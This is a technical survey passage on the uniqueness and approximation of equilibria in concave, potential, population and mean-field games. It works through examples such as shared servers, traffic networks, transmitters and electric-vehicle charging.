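Decades before Neyman, Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, found a condition for uniqueness that requires no potential. In a concave game, each agent's payoff is concave in its own choice. Compact, convex choice sets and continuous payoffs then guarantee that an equilibrium exists, by a fixed-point argument. For uniqueness, Rosen required positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different profiles x and y,

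Σᵢ rᵢ [∇ᵢuᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(y)]·(xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

Rosen called this condition diagonal strict concavity. Roughly, it means that when agents move together from one profile to another, the weighted average of their marginal payoffs in the direction of movement falls.

Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. No agent could gain by moving from x towards y or from y towards x, which gives two first-order inequalities for each agent. Multiplying these by the agent's weight and adding them over all agents shows that the sum defined above is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. Recent work still uses this argument. For example, *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves existence with a fixed-point theorem and uniqueness by adding the inequalities.

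Ui shows that a smooth potential game satisfies Rosen's condition with equal weights exactly when its potential is strictly concave. Rosen's theorem therefore covers games with strictly concave potentials, and it also covers some games with no potential. In one such game, three transmitters are arranged in a cycle, and each chooses a rate from a closed interval. Each transmitter receives a concave benefit minus its rate times its delay, where the delay is its own rate plus the full rate of the next transmitter in the cycle and half the rate of the third.

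Rosen's condition holds if G + Gᵀ has only negative eigenvalues, where G is the matrix with entries rᵢ ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. With equal weights and linear benefits, this sum has −4 on the diagonal and −3/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are −5/2 and −7. Strictly concave benefits lower them further. The equilibrium is therefore unique, although the game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential. The eigenvalues would stay negative as long as the interference between transmitters was less than 8/3 times its current strength.

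Ui proved that Rosen's condition also makes the correlated equilibrium unique, and that a weaker condition is enough. Under the weaker condition, the weight rᵢ on agent i's marginal payoffs can vary with the agent's own choice.

A change of variables can also help prove uniqueness, because a potential that is not concave in one set of variables may be concave in another. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026) replaces each firm's choice with its logarithm and proves that the resulting game has a strictly concave potential. Taking logarithms does not alter the equilibria, so the original game also has only one.

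A game can fail Rosen's test and still have a single equilibrium. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, study users who bid for shares of a link. In the simplest case, two users bid b₁ and b₂, and user i receives the share bᵢ/(b₁ + b₂) and pays bᵢ. The only equilibrium is for both to bid 1/4. But if user 2 bids nothing, user 1 gets the whole link with any positive bid, so its marginal payoff is the same at all of them. The sum in Rosen's condition is then zero, when it must be negative. They show that the matrix test fails for every choice of weights, and they prove uniqueness with a modified condition that first divides the bids by a function of all the bids.

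### Limits that agents share

The first-order proof assumed that each agent's options do not depend on the others' choices, which is false when agents share a capacity limit. Suppose two users choose rates x₁ and x₂ on a link that carries at most 1 in total, and each user's payoff rises with its own rate, with diminishing returns. The sum of the payoffs is a strictly concave potential, but every division of the full capacity is an equilibrium because neither user can take more unless the other takes less.

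For example, moving two identical users from the split (0.2, 0.8) towards (0.5, 0.5) would raise the potential. In the proof, each agent considers moving alone towards the better profile. Here the first user cannot increase its share because the link is full, and the second does not want to reduce its share.

Rosen dealt with shared capacity limits by selecting among the equilibria. At each equilibrium, every user has a shadow price for capacity, which is its gain per unit if it could exceed the limit slightly. In a normalised equilibrium, user i's shadow price is λ/rᵢ, where λ is the same for all users and the weights rᵢ are chosen. If the payoffs satisfy diagonal strict concavity with the same weights and the set of feasible profiles is compact, there is exactly one normalised equilibrium for those weights. With equal weights, all users face the same price, and in a game with a smooth concave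 potential the selected profile maximises the potential within the shared limit.

The designer still has to choose the weights. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, give an example with two electric cars that share a charging capacity of 1. Every split from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182) is an equilibrium, and equal shadow prices select (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the first car's cost by three changes neither its preferences nor the set of equilibria, but the selected split moves to about (0.659, 0.341). Equal shadow prices are therefore a sensible fairness rule only if the agents' costs are in comparable units. Uniqueness obtained this way comes partly from the designer's decision about how to compare the agents.

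### Payoffs with kinks

Smoothness may look like a technical detail, but without it a strictly concave potential can have infinitely many equilibria. Suppose two radios relay a data stream, one after the other, at rates x and y between 0 and 1. The stream gets through at the lower of the two rates. Each radio values this rate and pays for its own energy, so the first receives min(x, y) − x²/4 and the second min(x, y) − y²/4. A potential is

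P = min(x, y) − (x² + y²)/4.

The minimum is concave, and the energy term makes P strictly concave. Yet every profile (t, t) is an equilibrium. If the first radio goes below t, it loses more in throughput than it saves in energy. If it goes above t, it uses more energy without making the stream faster. The potential at (t, t) is t − t²/2, which ranges from 0 when both radios are silent to 1/2 at (1, 1), the only maximum.

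The first-order proof relies on the fact that, for a smooth function, the slope when both agents move together is the sum of the slopes when each moves alone. This fails for P at (t, t), where the slope is −t/2 when either radio raises its rate alone, but 1 − t rather than −t when both do so together. The same problem can occur with other bottlenecks in which the slowest participant limits everyone.

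If P is a smooth concave function plus a separate concave term for each agent that depends only on that agent's choice, every equilibrium still maximises P, even if the separate terms have kinks. The equilibrium can therefore still be unique under an electricity tariff whose unit price jumps once a household's own consumption passes a threshold.

### Whole-number choices

Many allocation problems do not offer a continuum of choices. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, shows what can go wrong with two players who both receive

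v = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2.

If each player chooses any number from 0 to 1, v is a strictly concave potential and the only equilibrium is (7/18, 4/9). If each must choose 0 or 1, the values of v are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are now equilibria, although only (0, 0) maximises v. To get from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the players would have to pass through a worse profile. On the continuum, they could take small steps along a path on which v rises at first.

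If the players can randomise, each chooses a probability, so the choice sets are convex again. But if p and q are the two players' probabilities of choosing 1, the expected potential is −2p/3 − q/2 + pq, which is not concave because of the pq term. Randomisation also adds a third equilibrium at p = 1/2 and q = 2/3, where the expected potential is −1/3, lower than at either of the other two.

Ui proposes a substitute for concavity, the larger midpoint property, for games in which each agent chooses from a range of consecutive whole numbers. A step changes one agent's number by 1. For any two profiles two steps apart (the endpoints), the best of the profiles one step from both (the midpoints) must have a higher potential than the worse endpoint. If the endpoints have equal potential, the best midpoint must be at least as high. In the table, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are two steps apart. Their better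 midpoint has potential −1/2, which is below the endpoints' minimum of −1/6, so v lacks the property.

If the potential has this property, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it maximises the potential. Any other profile can be reached from an equilibrium by always taking the step towards it that gives the highest potential. The first step cannot raise the potential, because it changes one agent's action at an equilibrium. No later step can raise it either, because the first rise would follow a fall or a level step, and the profile between those two steps would then have a lower potential than the property allows.

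A sum of separate concave functions, one for each agent's choice, always has the larger midpoint property. *Hybrid Centralized-Distributed Resource Allocation for Device-to-Device Communication Underlaying Cellular Networks* (2015) shows that the property holds for a game in which devices that communicate directly with each other choose among discrete power levels, and uses it to characterise the game's equilibria. The property does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, because several profiles may maximise the potential. Ui left open whether the property forces correlated equilibria to be mixtures of maximisers, as concavity does when choices are continuous.

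The property is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-server game with four users shows. Two profiles with three users on A and a different user on B both have a potential of −2.25. The profiles halfway between them have two or four users on A and a potential of −2.5, so the property fails. Yet all four pure equilibria maximise the potential. They differ only in which user is on B, and because the users are interchangeable, no condition on the potential could single out one equilibrium.

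### Curvature with many agents

A potential can be strictly concave for every number of agents and still become almost flat in some directions as that number grows. Suppose the price in the Cournot game depends on average output instead of total output, so that it equals a − bQ/N, which is a natural way to model a market that grows with the number of suppliers. Then b/N replaces b in the Hessian, and the eigenvalues become −b/N and −b(N + 1)/N. The curvature stays close to b when all agents change output by the same amount, but for changes that leave total output fixed it is b/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

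The exact equilibrium remains unique, but many very different profiles are now approximate equilibria. If an agent's output differs from its equilibrium value by d while the total is at its equilibrium value, the agent can gain at most bd²/(4N) by changing its output alone. With N = 100, b = 1 and a − c = 10, each agent supplies about 9.9 units at the equilibrium and earns about 0.98. If half of them supply one unit more and the other half one unit less, no agent can gain more than 0.0025 by changing alone. But if all of them supply one unit more, the price falls below the unit cost, and any one agent could gain about 9.8 by supplying nothing.

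Adding a cost of κxᵢ²/2 for each agent, with κ > 0, would lower every eigenvalue by κ and so keep the curvature from vanishing. Without such a cost, if agents in a large market are close to equilibrium in terms of payoffs, we can infer a lot about average output but little about any particular agent's output. Weak curvature can also slow methods that find the equilibrium by increasing the potential, even though the potential has only one maximum.

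## What does a mean-field game replace, and how large is the error?

In the Cournot market that grows with the number of suppliers, an agent's payoff depends on its own output and the average output, and hardly on how much each of the other suppliers produces individually. Mean-field games take this idea to its limit by letting each agent respond only to the distribution of the population. At a mean-field equilibrium, the agents' optimal responses reproduce that distribution.

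The simplest case is a population game, a one-shot game with a continuum of agents in which payoffs depend on the share of agents choosing each option. A single agent does not affect these shares, so it can take the current payoffs as given. The shares are in equilibrium if every option in use has a payoff at least as high as that of every other option.

### Two servers with a continuum of users

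Let m be the share of users on server A. The delay is m on A and 1/2 + (1 − m) on B. If m is below 3/4, A is faster and users on B want to move there. If m is above 3/4, users on A want to leave. The only equilibrium is m = 3/4, where both delays are 3/4. (Some options may be empty at an equilibrium. If the fixed delay on B were 3/2 instead of 1/2, everyone would use A and wait 1.)

In every exact equilibrium with N users, the share on A is within 1/(2N) of 3/4. With ten users, it is 0.7 or 0.8.

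The population game does not determine which users go to which server. If nobody assigns places, each user can pick A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Suppose that all the others do this. A user who goes to A can expect to find 3(N − 1)/4 others there, so its expected delay is

(1 + 3(N − 1)/4)/N = 3/4 + 1/(4N).

On B, the same calculation gives 3/4 + 3/(4N). A user who randomises like the others waits 3/4 + 3/(8N) on average, and always choosing A would shorten that wait by 1/(8N). Randomising is therefore an approximate equilibrium with epsilon equal to 1/(8N), which is 0.00125 for N = 100.

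The gain arises because the user itself adds to the load. Choosing A for certain adds a quarter of a user to the expected number on A, whereas choosing B for certain adds three quarters of a user to the expected number on B.

### Where the error comes from

Randomising also causes sampling error, because the share of users who choose A is rarely exactly 3/4. With 100 users, the number on A has a standard deviation of about 4.3. If 80 users choose A, each waits 0.80, but one who switched to B would wait 0.71. A user who could switch after seeing the outcome would save 0.09, which is 72 times what a user who has to decide in advance could save.

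The random variation in the share is of order 1/√N, which shrinks much more slowly than 1/N. This variation doesn't affect the earlier calculation because the delays are linear, so the extra delay when A is crowded cancels the time saved when A is quiet.

This cancellation fails if the delay function has a kink. Suppose A's delay rises three times as fast once its share exceeds 3/4. The population game still has its equilibrium at 3/4, but a share above that level now adds more delay than an equal shortfall removes. If every other user chooses A with probability 3/4 and B otherwise, a user who always chooses B can reduce their expected delay by about 0.024 when N = 100 and about 0.0026 when N = 10,000, so the gain shrinks only about ninefold when the number of users grows a hundredfold.

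The error is typically of order 1/N when there is no sampling noise or when payoffs are smooth enough for the noise to cancel to first order. If payoffs are only continuous with bounded slopes, the error can be of order 1/√N. These rates hold when payoffs depend on averages over the population. The error may shrink more slowly if payoffs can depend on every detail of the distribution and an agent's state has many dimensions.

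### Agents whose situation changes over time

In many allocation problems, agents plan ahead while their circumstances change. *A Mean Field Games Formulation of Network Based Auction Dynamics* (Caines, 2012) describes mobile phones that share a base station. Each phone's channel fades and recovers at random, and the phone adjusts its transmission power in response. Its signal quality is its received power divided by the sum of background noise and a multiple of the other phones' average received power. If all phones raise their power, they mostly increase the interference for each other. To plan perfectly, a phone would have to follow every other phone's channel, but in a mean-field game it only needs to know how the distribution of channels across the phones changes over time.

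Two groups developed this approach independently in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from physics, where mean-field models describe large numbers of interacting particles. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Economists had used similar models since the 1990s, according to Cardaliaguet and Porretta's *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory*.

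In a simple version, each agent has a state x, such as a battery level or a position. It chooses the speed a at which x changes, and independent random noise of strength ν also moves x. Changing the state costs a²/2 per unit of time. The agent receives F(x, m) per unit of time and G(x, m) at the final time T, where m is the distribution of all agents' states. Let V(t, x) be the highest payoff that an agent in state x at time t can expect from then on. The game is described by a pair of equations:

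−∂V/∂t = νΔV + |∇V|²/2 + F(x, m), with V(T, x) = G(x, m(T)),

∂m/∂t = νΔm − div(m∇V), with m(0, x) = m₀(x).

The equation for V, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, describes one agent's optimal plan. It is solved backward in time because V is known at the end, when it equals the final payoff. An agent's best speed is a = ∇V, which takes it towards states with higher value. At that speed it gains |∇V|² per unit of time and loses half of this to the penalty for moving. The net gain, ½|∇V|², accounts for the middle term.

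The equation for m, a Fokker–Planck equation, describes the population forward in time from the known initial distribution m₀. The term with ∇V moves the agents at their chosen speeds, and νΔm spreads them out to account for the noise.

The equations must be solved together, because V depends on the future distribution and m depends on the agents' plans. The consistency condition requires the distribution that agents expect when they plan to be the one their plans produce. A pair (V, m) that solves both equations is a mean-field equilibrium. No agent can gain by deviating alone, since every agent already follows an optimal plan and one agent's deviation leaves m unchanged.

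The noise must be independent across agents so that it averages out and leaves a predictable distribution. If a shock such as a heatwave affects all agents at once, the distribution becomes random. Cardaliaguet and Porretta handle this with the master equation, in which an agent's value depends on time, its own state and the current distribution. They also use the equation to show that equilibria of games with finitely many players converge to the mean-field equilibrium. This is the converse of showing that mean-field strategies are nearly optimal in a finite game.

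### What an agent needs to know

The solution is especially simple when dynamics are linear and losses are quadratic. In an example from Caines, an agent with state x and control u loses (x − z)² + ru² per unit of time, where the target z depends on the population's average state. Its optimal control has the form

u = −(b/r)(Πx + s(t)),

where b measures how strongly the control moves the state. The agent computes the constant Π from its own parameters, and the function s(t) from the predicted path of the population average. It then needs to observe only its own state.

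Caines cites a 2003 theorem that, under technical conditions and for any epsilon above zero, no agent can gain more than epsilon by deviating from these controls once the population is large enough. This holds even if the deviating agent can observe every other agent's state.

For more general nonlinear games, Djete and Touzi (2026, *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*) credit Huang and colleagues with showing that the possible gain is of order 1/√N, the rate one would expect from sampling error. In Huang and colleagues' model, the other agents affect an agent through a population average in which each has weight 1/N.

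### Computing an equilibrium in discrete time

A computer usually works with a version that has finitely many states and time steps. Let r(x, a, m) be the payoff for taking action a in state x when the distribution is m, and let p(y | x, a, m) be the probability of moving to state y. The backward equation becomes

V_t(x) = max over a of [r(x, a, m_t) + Σ_y p(y | x, a, m_t) V_{t+1}(y)],

starting from the known final payoff at time T. If agents in state x choose action a with probability π_t(a | x), the forward equation is

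m_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x Σ_a m_t(x) π_t(a | x) p(y | x, a, m_t).

A mean-field equilibrium can then be found as a fixed point:

1. Guess the distribution at every time step, starting from the known m₀.
2. Work backward from the last step to find the best action in each state.
3. Work forward from m₀ to find the distributions that these actions produce.
4. If they match the guess closely enough, stop. Otherwise, move the guess towards them and go back to step 2.

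Whether the procedure converges often depends on how far the guess moves towards the best response at each step. In the two-server game, suppose the first guess is that everyone uses B. The best response is for everyone to use A, and the best response to that is for everyone to use B. If the guess moves all the way each time, it alternates between the two forever. If it moves 1/2 of the way, then 1/3, then 1/4, the guessed share on A goes from 0 to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. At 3/4 both servers are equally good, so choosing A with probability 3/4 is optimal and reproduces the guess.

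Repeated full steps converge to a single fixed point if the map from a guess to the resulting distribution is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least some fixed proportion.

When a system runs indefinitely, we can look for a stationary equilibrium instead of a whole path. Saldi (2023), in *Linear Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, defines this as a policy and a distribution such that the policy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows the policy. In Saldi's model, each agent is randomly paired with another at every step, so payoffs and transition probabilities depend linearly on the distribution. Saldi proves that the stationary policy is an approximate equilibrium when the number of agents, N, is large, gives an explicit formula for the error, and provides an algorithm that is guaranteed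 to converge.

### When is the equilibrium unique?

A mean-field game can have several equilibria. Suppose users choose between two messaging services, and each user's payoff is the share of the population on the same service. This game has three equilibria, with users all on the first service, all on the second, or split evenly between them.

The usual condition for uniqueness is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. In a population game where option x pays F(x, m), it requires that

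∫ [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)] (m − m′)(dx) < 0

for any two different distributions m and m′. Roughly, when the population shifts, payoffs must fall at the options that gain users relative to those that lose users. If the share on server A rises by d, A's payoff falls by d and B's rises by d, so the expression equals −2d² and the condition holds. For the messaging services it equals +2d², and the condition fails.

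Monotonicity implies that there is at most one equilibrium, by the same kind of argument used with Rosen's condition for finitely many agents. If m and m′ were two different equilibria, then at the payoffs produced by m, the average payoff over m would be at least the average over m′, and the same would hold with m and m′ swapped. Adding these two inequalities would make the integral above at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

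In the dynamic game above, it is enough for F and G to satisfy the condition with "≤" in place of "<". Take two solutions (V, m) and (V′, m′) with the same initial distribution. Differentiating the integral of (V − V′)(m − m′) with respect to time, and then integrating from 0 to T, gives

½ ∫∫ (m + m′) |∇V − ∇V′|² dx dt = ∫∫ [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)] (m − m′) dx dt + ∫ [G(x, m(T)) − G(x, m′(T))] (m(T) − m′(T)) dx.

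The left side cannot be negative and the right side cannot be positive, so both are zero. The speeds ∇V and ∇V′ therefore agree wherever there are agents. Both populations start from the same distribution and move in the same way, so m = m′. This proof assumes that the cost of moving does not depend on the distribution. If crowding also raises the cost of moving, uniqueness requires a stronger condition.

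### Agents with different constraints

The basic theory assumes that agents are interchangeable, that each has little influence on the distribution, and that payoffs depend smoothly on it. Huang and colleagues relax the first assumption by allowing a finite number of classes of agents, provided that the proportion in each class converges as N grows. The equations then include one distribution per class. The assumption that each agent has little influence is harder to relax. A data centre that uses half of a region's electricity does not become negligible when more households join the grid, and an agent on a sparse graph may depend heavily on a few neighbours.

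*Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (Grammatico, Parise and colleagues, 2016) lets each agent choose a vector, such as a charging schedule, from its own closed, bounded and convex constraint set. Each agent's cost is quadratic and depends on its own choice and a weighted average of all choices. The weights must stay within a fixed bound as the population grows.

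A coordinator broadcasts a guess z of the agents' average choice. Each agent replies with its best choice, treating z as fixed, and the coordinator uses the average reply to update z. The coordinator does not need to know anyone's constraints. At a fixed point, the average reply equals z, and no agent can gain more than O(1/N) by deviating, where N is the number of agents. There is no sampling error because z is matched to the average over the actual agents, so the only error comes from each agent ignoring its own effect on that average.

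In one example, electric vehicles need to charge overnight. The electricity price in each period is 2c(z + d), where z is the average charging rate, d is other demand, and c is a positive constant. A vehicle that only minimised its bill would put as much charging as possible into the cheapest periods, so a small change in price could shift its whole schedule. To avoid these jumps, the model adds a penalty of δ times the squared distance between the vehicle's schedule and z.

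Without the vehicle's limits, raising z by one unit in some period would change its reply by 1 − c/δ units. When δ is less than c/2, this change is below −1, so a full step overshoots the fixed point by more than the original error. The limits keep the schedules bounded, but prices can still oscillate forever. Grammatico and colleagues prove that full steps converge if δ is greater than c/2. With suitably shrinking steps, the procedure converges for any positive δ.

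They also simulated firms that make the same product but differ in capacity and in how fast they can change production. In populations of up to 400 firms, the most any firm could gain by deviating shrank towards zero as the number of firms grew.

Because a single coordinator may not be able to reach every agent, *Multi-Population Aggregative Games* (Kebriaei, Sadati-Savadkoohi and colleagues, 2021) divides the agents into populations, each with its own coordinator. Each coordinator repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates and adds its own agents' replies. The procedure converges to an approximate equilibrium if the agents' replies to two signals never differ by more than the signals do, and if the coordinators' network is connected over time. The error is still inversely proportional to population size.

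### Agents far from the rest

Most error bounds for mean-field games concern expected gains, so they don't rule out large gains for a few unusual agents. This matters when initial states are unbounded. Suppose each agent's outcome depends on the average state of 10,000 agents. An agent that starts at 100 has a negligible effect, changing the average by 0.01, but one that starts at a million changes it by 100.

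Djete and Touzi define an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium to deal with such cases. In a game with n agents, no agent whose initial state lies within a distance n^δ of the origin can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. The definition doesn't limit what agents further out can gain. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the limit applies to every agent that starts within a distance of 100 from the origin.

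By the theorem, the mean-field strategy meets this standard for any positive epsilon once n is large enough. The permitted values of δ depend on how sensitive outcomes are to extreme states. If outcomes depend smoothly on the average state, δ can be any number below 1. The covered region grows with n, so the exempt share of the population tends to zero. If all states lie within fixed bounds, the region eventually includes everyone. The theorem does not give a rate, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how many agents are enough for a particular epsilon.

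### When requests are granted in full or not at all

*A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) analyses a game in which smooth dependence fails. Each of n players privately knows how many units of a resource it needs and submits a request. A controller grants the smallest requests first and rejects any request that it cannot fill completely. A player's payoff is the useful amount it receives, minus any cost of making the request. A larger request is worth more if granted but is more likely to be rejected.

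Lee first replaces the other players' requests with their average, as in an ordinary mean-field game. The amount left over for a given request is then certain, so requests below a threshold always succeed and those above it always fail. If resources are scarce, players ask for what they need, up to the cap that makes the average request equal the number of units per player.

For example, suppose needs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and requests are free. If players cap their requests at k, the average request is 1 − e^(−k). With 80 units for 100 players, this equals the 0.8 units available per player when k is about 1.61. With 100 or 120 units, no finite cap exists because the average request stays below 1 for every finite k, so players should always ask for everything they need.

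This ignores random variation in total demand. The needs of 100 players add up to 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so 100 units are too few almost half the time. Lee's second approximation therefore treats the total of the smaller requests as a Gaussian random variable, and the probability of success falls gradually as a request grows. Lee gives mathematical tractability as the main reason for this step, but it also changes the answer:

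| Units for 100 players | Cap without random variation | Point where players first hold back, with random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | none | 17.28 |
| 100 | none | 3.53 |

With 120 units, the correction makes no practical difference because only about one player in 30 million needs more than 17.28 units. With 100 units, about 3% of players need more than 3.53 units, so they ask for less than they need.

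In equilibrium, these players' requests rise with need, but more slowly than need itself, so that every request in this range has the same expected payoff. If they all requested 3.53, a larger request would have a higher expected payoff, whereas if they all requested their full need, a larger request would have a lower one. Players who need more than about 5.03 units all make the same request. Lee proves that a step-by-step construction always finds such an equilibrium of the Gaussian game. In the original game with finitely many players, this equilibrium is only approximate, and the possible gain from deviating goes to zero as n grows.

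## When does a very large game still have a potential?

In a finite game, a potential is used to compare two profiles that differ in one agent's choice. This comparison is useless with a continuum of agents, because one agent's switch changes neither the distribution nor any function of it. The slope of the potential has to match incentives instead.

Let xᵢ be the share of agents who choose option i, and Fᵢ(x) the payoff of that option. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, calls a smooth function f a potential if

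∂f/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ(x) for every option i.

If a small share h of the population moves from option j to option i, f changes by about h(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), so f rises whenever agents move to a better option. For the two servers, f = −x_A²/2 − x_B/2 − x_B²/2. Since the shares add up to 1, f is highest at the equilibrium, x_A = 3/4.

If payoffs are differentiable, a potential exists exactly when

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of options i and j.

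Sandholm calls this externality symmetry. It means that a newcomer to option i affects the users of j as much as a newcomer to j affects the users of i.

The symmetry test can be too strict if applied literally. Suppose commuters choose between cars and trams, and cars delay trams but trams do not delay cars. A car trip takes x_car and a tram trip takes 1/4 + x_car/2. If payoffs are negative travel times, the two cross-effects are 0 and −1/2, so symmetry fails. But the test measures the effect of adding commuters, whereas the population in this game is fixed and commuters can only switch between car and tram. Only the difference between the two payoffs therefore matters, and integrating it gives the potential x_car/4 − x_car²/4, which is highest at the equilibrium, x_car = 1/2.

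*Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) therefore requires only that differences between the slopes of f match differences between payoffs. This definition is equivalent to the older one, because one can always redefine payoffs for populations of other sizes so that the older test succeeds. With n options, one option serves as a reference, and the others' payoff advantages over it are written as functions of their n − 1 shares. The newer test requires symmetry only among these n − 1 functions. With two options there is nothing to check, so every continuous two-option game with a single population has a potential.

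Potential and equilibrium are related much as before. Milchtaich (2024) proves in *Potential in Population Games* that every local maximum of the potential is an equilibrium, that every equilibrium is a global maximum if the potential is concave, and that there is at most one equilibrium if the potential is strictly concave. These results hold even where f has kinks, because the definition fixes the slope of f in every direction in which the population can move.

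If the potential is not concave, an equilibrium may even minimise it. For the two messaging services, the potential f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 is lowest at the even split. That split is an equilibrium of the population game because both services give a payoff of 1/2. With 100 users, it is no longer an equilibrium, because a user who switches joins 50 others and raises their payoff to 0.51.

### Beckmann's traffic potential

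Suppose drivers choose routes through a road network, and crossing link ℓ takes a time c_ℓ(u) when a mass u of drivers uses it. A route's payoff is minus the sum of the delays on its links. An extra driver on route i slows everyone on route j by the sum of the slopes c′_ℓ over the links that the routes have in common. An extra driver on j slows everyone on i by the same sum, so symmetry holds on any network. With u_ℓ as the load on link ℓ, the potential is

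f = −Σ_ℓ ∫₀^{u_ℓ} c_ℓ(z) dz.

Adding a small mass h of drivers to route i raises the load on each of its links by h. This lowers f by about h times the route's delay, as the definition requires. The formula is Rosenthal's with an integral in place of the sum. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten used it before him, in 1956, to characterise traffic equilibria and find conditions under which the equilibrium is unique.

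If delays never fall as load rises, each integral is a convex function of the link's load. Loads are sums of route shares, so f is concave in the route shares and every equilibrium maximises f. If delays strictly rise with load, f is also strictly concave in the loads, so all equilibria have the same loads.

Sandholm also concludes that the equilibrium itself is unique. This is true of parallel links, where each route is a single link, but not of every network. Suppose each trip has two stages, and each stage offers an upper and a lower link whose delay equals its load, the fraction of drivers using it. In equilibrium half the drivers use each link, and every trip takes 1. The drivers who take the upper link first can split between the two second-stage links in any proportion, as long as the other drivers split so that each link still carries half the total. Strictly rising delays therefore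 determine the load and travel time on every link, but not how many drivers take each route.

### Limits of finite potential games

For N users of the two servers, Rosenthal's potential divided by N equals f − 1/(2N) at every split. With three of four users on A, for example, f is −0.4375 and the potential divided by N is −2.25/4 = −0.5625. The difference, 1/(2N), doesn't depend on the split, so it doesn't affect incentives, and it goes to zero as N grows.

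Sandholm proves a general version for identical agents whose payoffs depend only on how many choose each option. In a finite potential game of this kind, one can write an agent's payoff as the potential with the agent present minus the potential with the agent absent. Let f_N be the potential divided by N. Removing a user of option i lowers that option's share by 1/N, so the payoff is

N [f_N(x) − f_N(x − eᵢ/N)],

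where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. As N grows, this becomes the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ of the limit.

Sandholm requires the gap between f_N and f to become flat as N grows. Convergence of the values alone is not enough, because payoffs depend on differences in f_N multiplied by N. A ripple of height 1/N in f_N vanishes in the limit, but it can still change payoffs by an amount that does not shrink. If the gap becomes flat, payoffs converge uniformly, and the limit is a population game with potential f. Conversely, N times any smooth f is the potential of some finite game with N agents, so every population game with a potential is a limit of this kind.

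One finite result does not survive. As Sandholm notes, the equivalence between exact potential games and congestion games fails for a continuum.

Milchtaich gives a connection that holds for finite N. If N interchangeable agents all randomise in the same way, the finite game's expected potential divided by N is a potential for the game in which one agent chooses its probabilities against that common behaviour. In the two-server game with N = 100, users are at an exact equilibrium if each picks A with probability of about 0.7525, compared with 0.75 in the population game.

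### Potential mean-field games

The same idea works when agents plan ahead. In the dynamic model of the previous section, an agent in state x receives F(x, m) − a²/2 per unit of time while moving at speed a, and G(x, m) at the end. This is a potential mean-field game if there are functions Φ(m) and Γ(m) of the distribution whose slopes are F and G. The slope F(x, m) is the rate at which Φ rises as mass is added at state x, apart from a term that is the same for all states.

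One can then find an equilibrium by solving a mean-field control problem. A planner chooses a speed a(t, x) for every agent at every time and state to maximise

∫₀ᵀ [Φ(m_t) − ½ ∫ a(t, x)² m_t(dx)] dt + Γ(m_T),

where m_t is the distribution that these speeds produce. To see why a solution is an equilibrium, let a small fraction ε of the agents follow a different plan. The objective changes by about ε times what one agent would gain from that plan if the distribution stayed as it was. At a maximum this change cannot be positive, so no agent can gain. The first-order conditions of the control problem are the forward–backward equations.

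The planner's objective differs from total welfare, as a static case in Li and Zhang's *Optimization Perspectives of Mean-Field Games* shows. The case can be read as N users of a link who would each like to send one unit of data, where each unit takes a time equal to the average amount sent, x̄. User i's payoff is −(xᵢ − 1)² − xᵢx̄. The delays add up to Nx̄², but the mean-field objective contains only Nx̄²/2, because no user accounts for the delay it causes the others.

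| Function to maximise | Data per user | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact potential of the finite game | 2N/(3N + 1) | 0.664 |
| Mean-field objective | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Total payoff | 1/2 | 0.500 |

If everyone sends 2/3, a user can gain 1/(9N(N + 1)) by deviating, or about 0.00001 for N = 100. The mean-field objective is a very good guide to this game's equilibrium but a poor guide to its best outcome.

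Li and Zhang prove for a wider class of games that, under a duality condition, every solution of such a problem is a mean-field equilibrium. If the delay per unit never falls as the average rises, every mean-field equilibrium is also a solution. Neither result requires the finite game to have a potential, and it has none in one of their examples, where the cost per unit is the logarithm of the average.

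### Potentials that are slightly wrong

Suppose the delay per unit on the link is x̄² instead of x̄. If user i sends a little more data, the user's total delay rises at the rate x̄² + 2xᵢx̄/N. The second term is the delay that the extra data add to the user's own traffic, so it is larger for heavy users. Because of this term, the cross-derivatives of the payoffs of users i and j differ by 2|xᵢ − xⱼ|/N², and the finite game has no exact potential. As N → ∞, the term disappears, and the congestion part of the payoff has the potential −x̄³/3.

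This game belongs to a family of examples that Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, use to connect finite games with mean-field games. They work with alpha-potentials. A function P is an alpha-potential if, for every agent i, any two of its options aᵢ and bᵢ, and any choices of the others,

| [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] | ≤ α.

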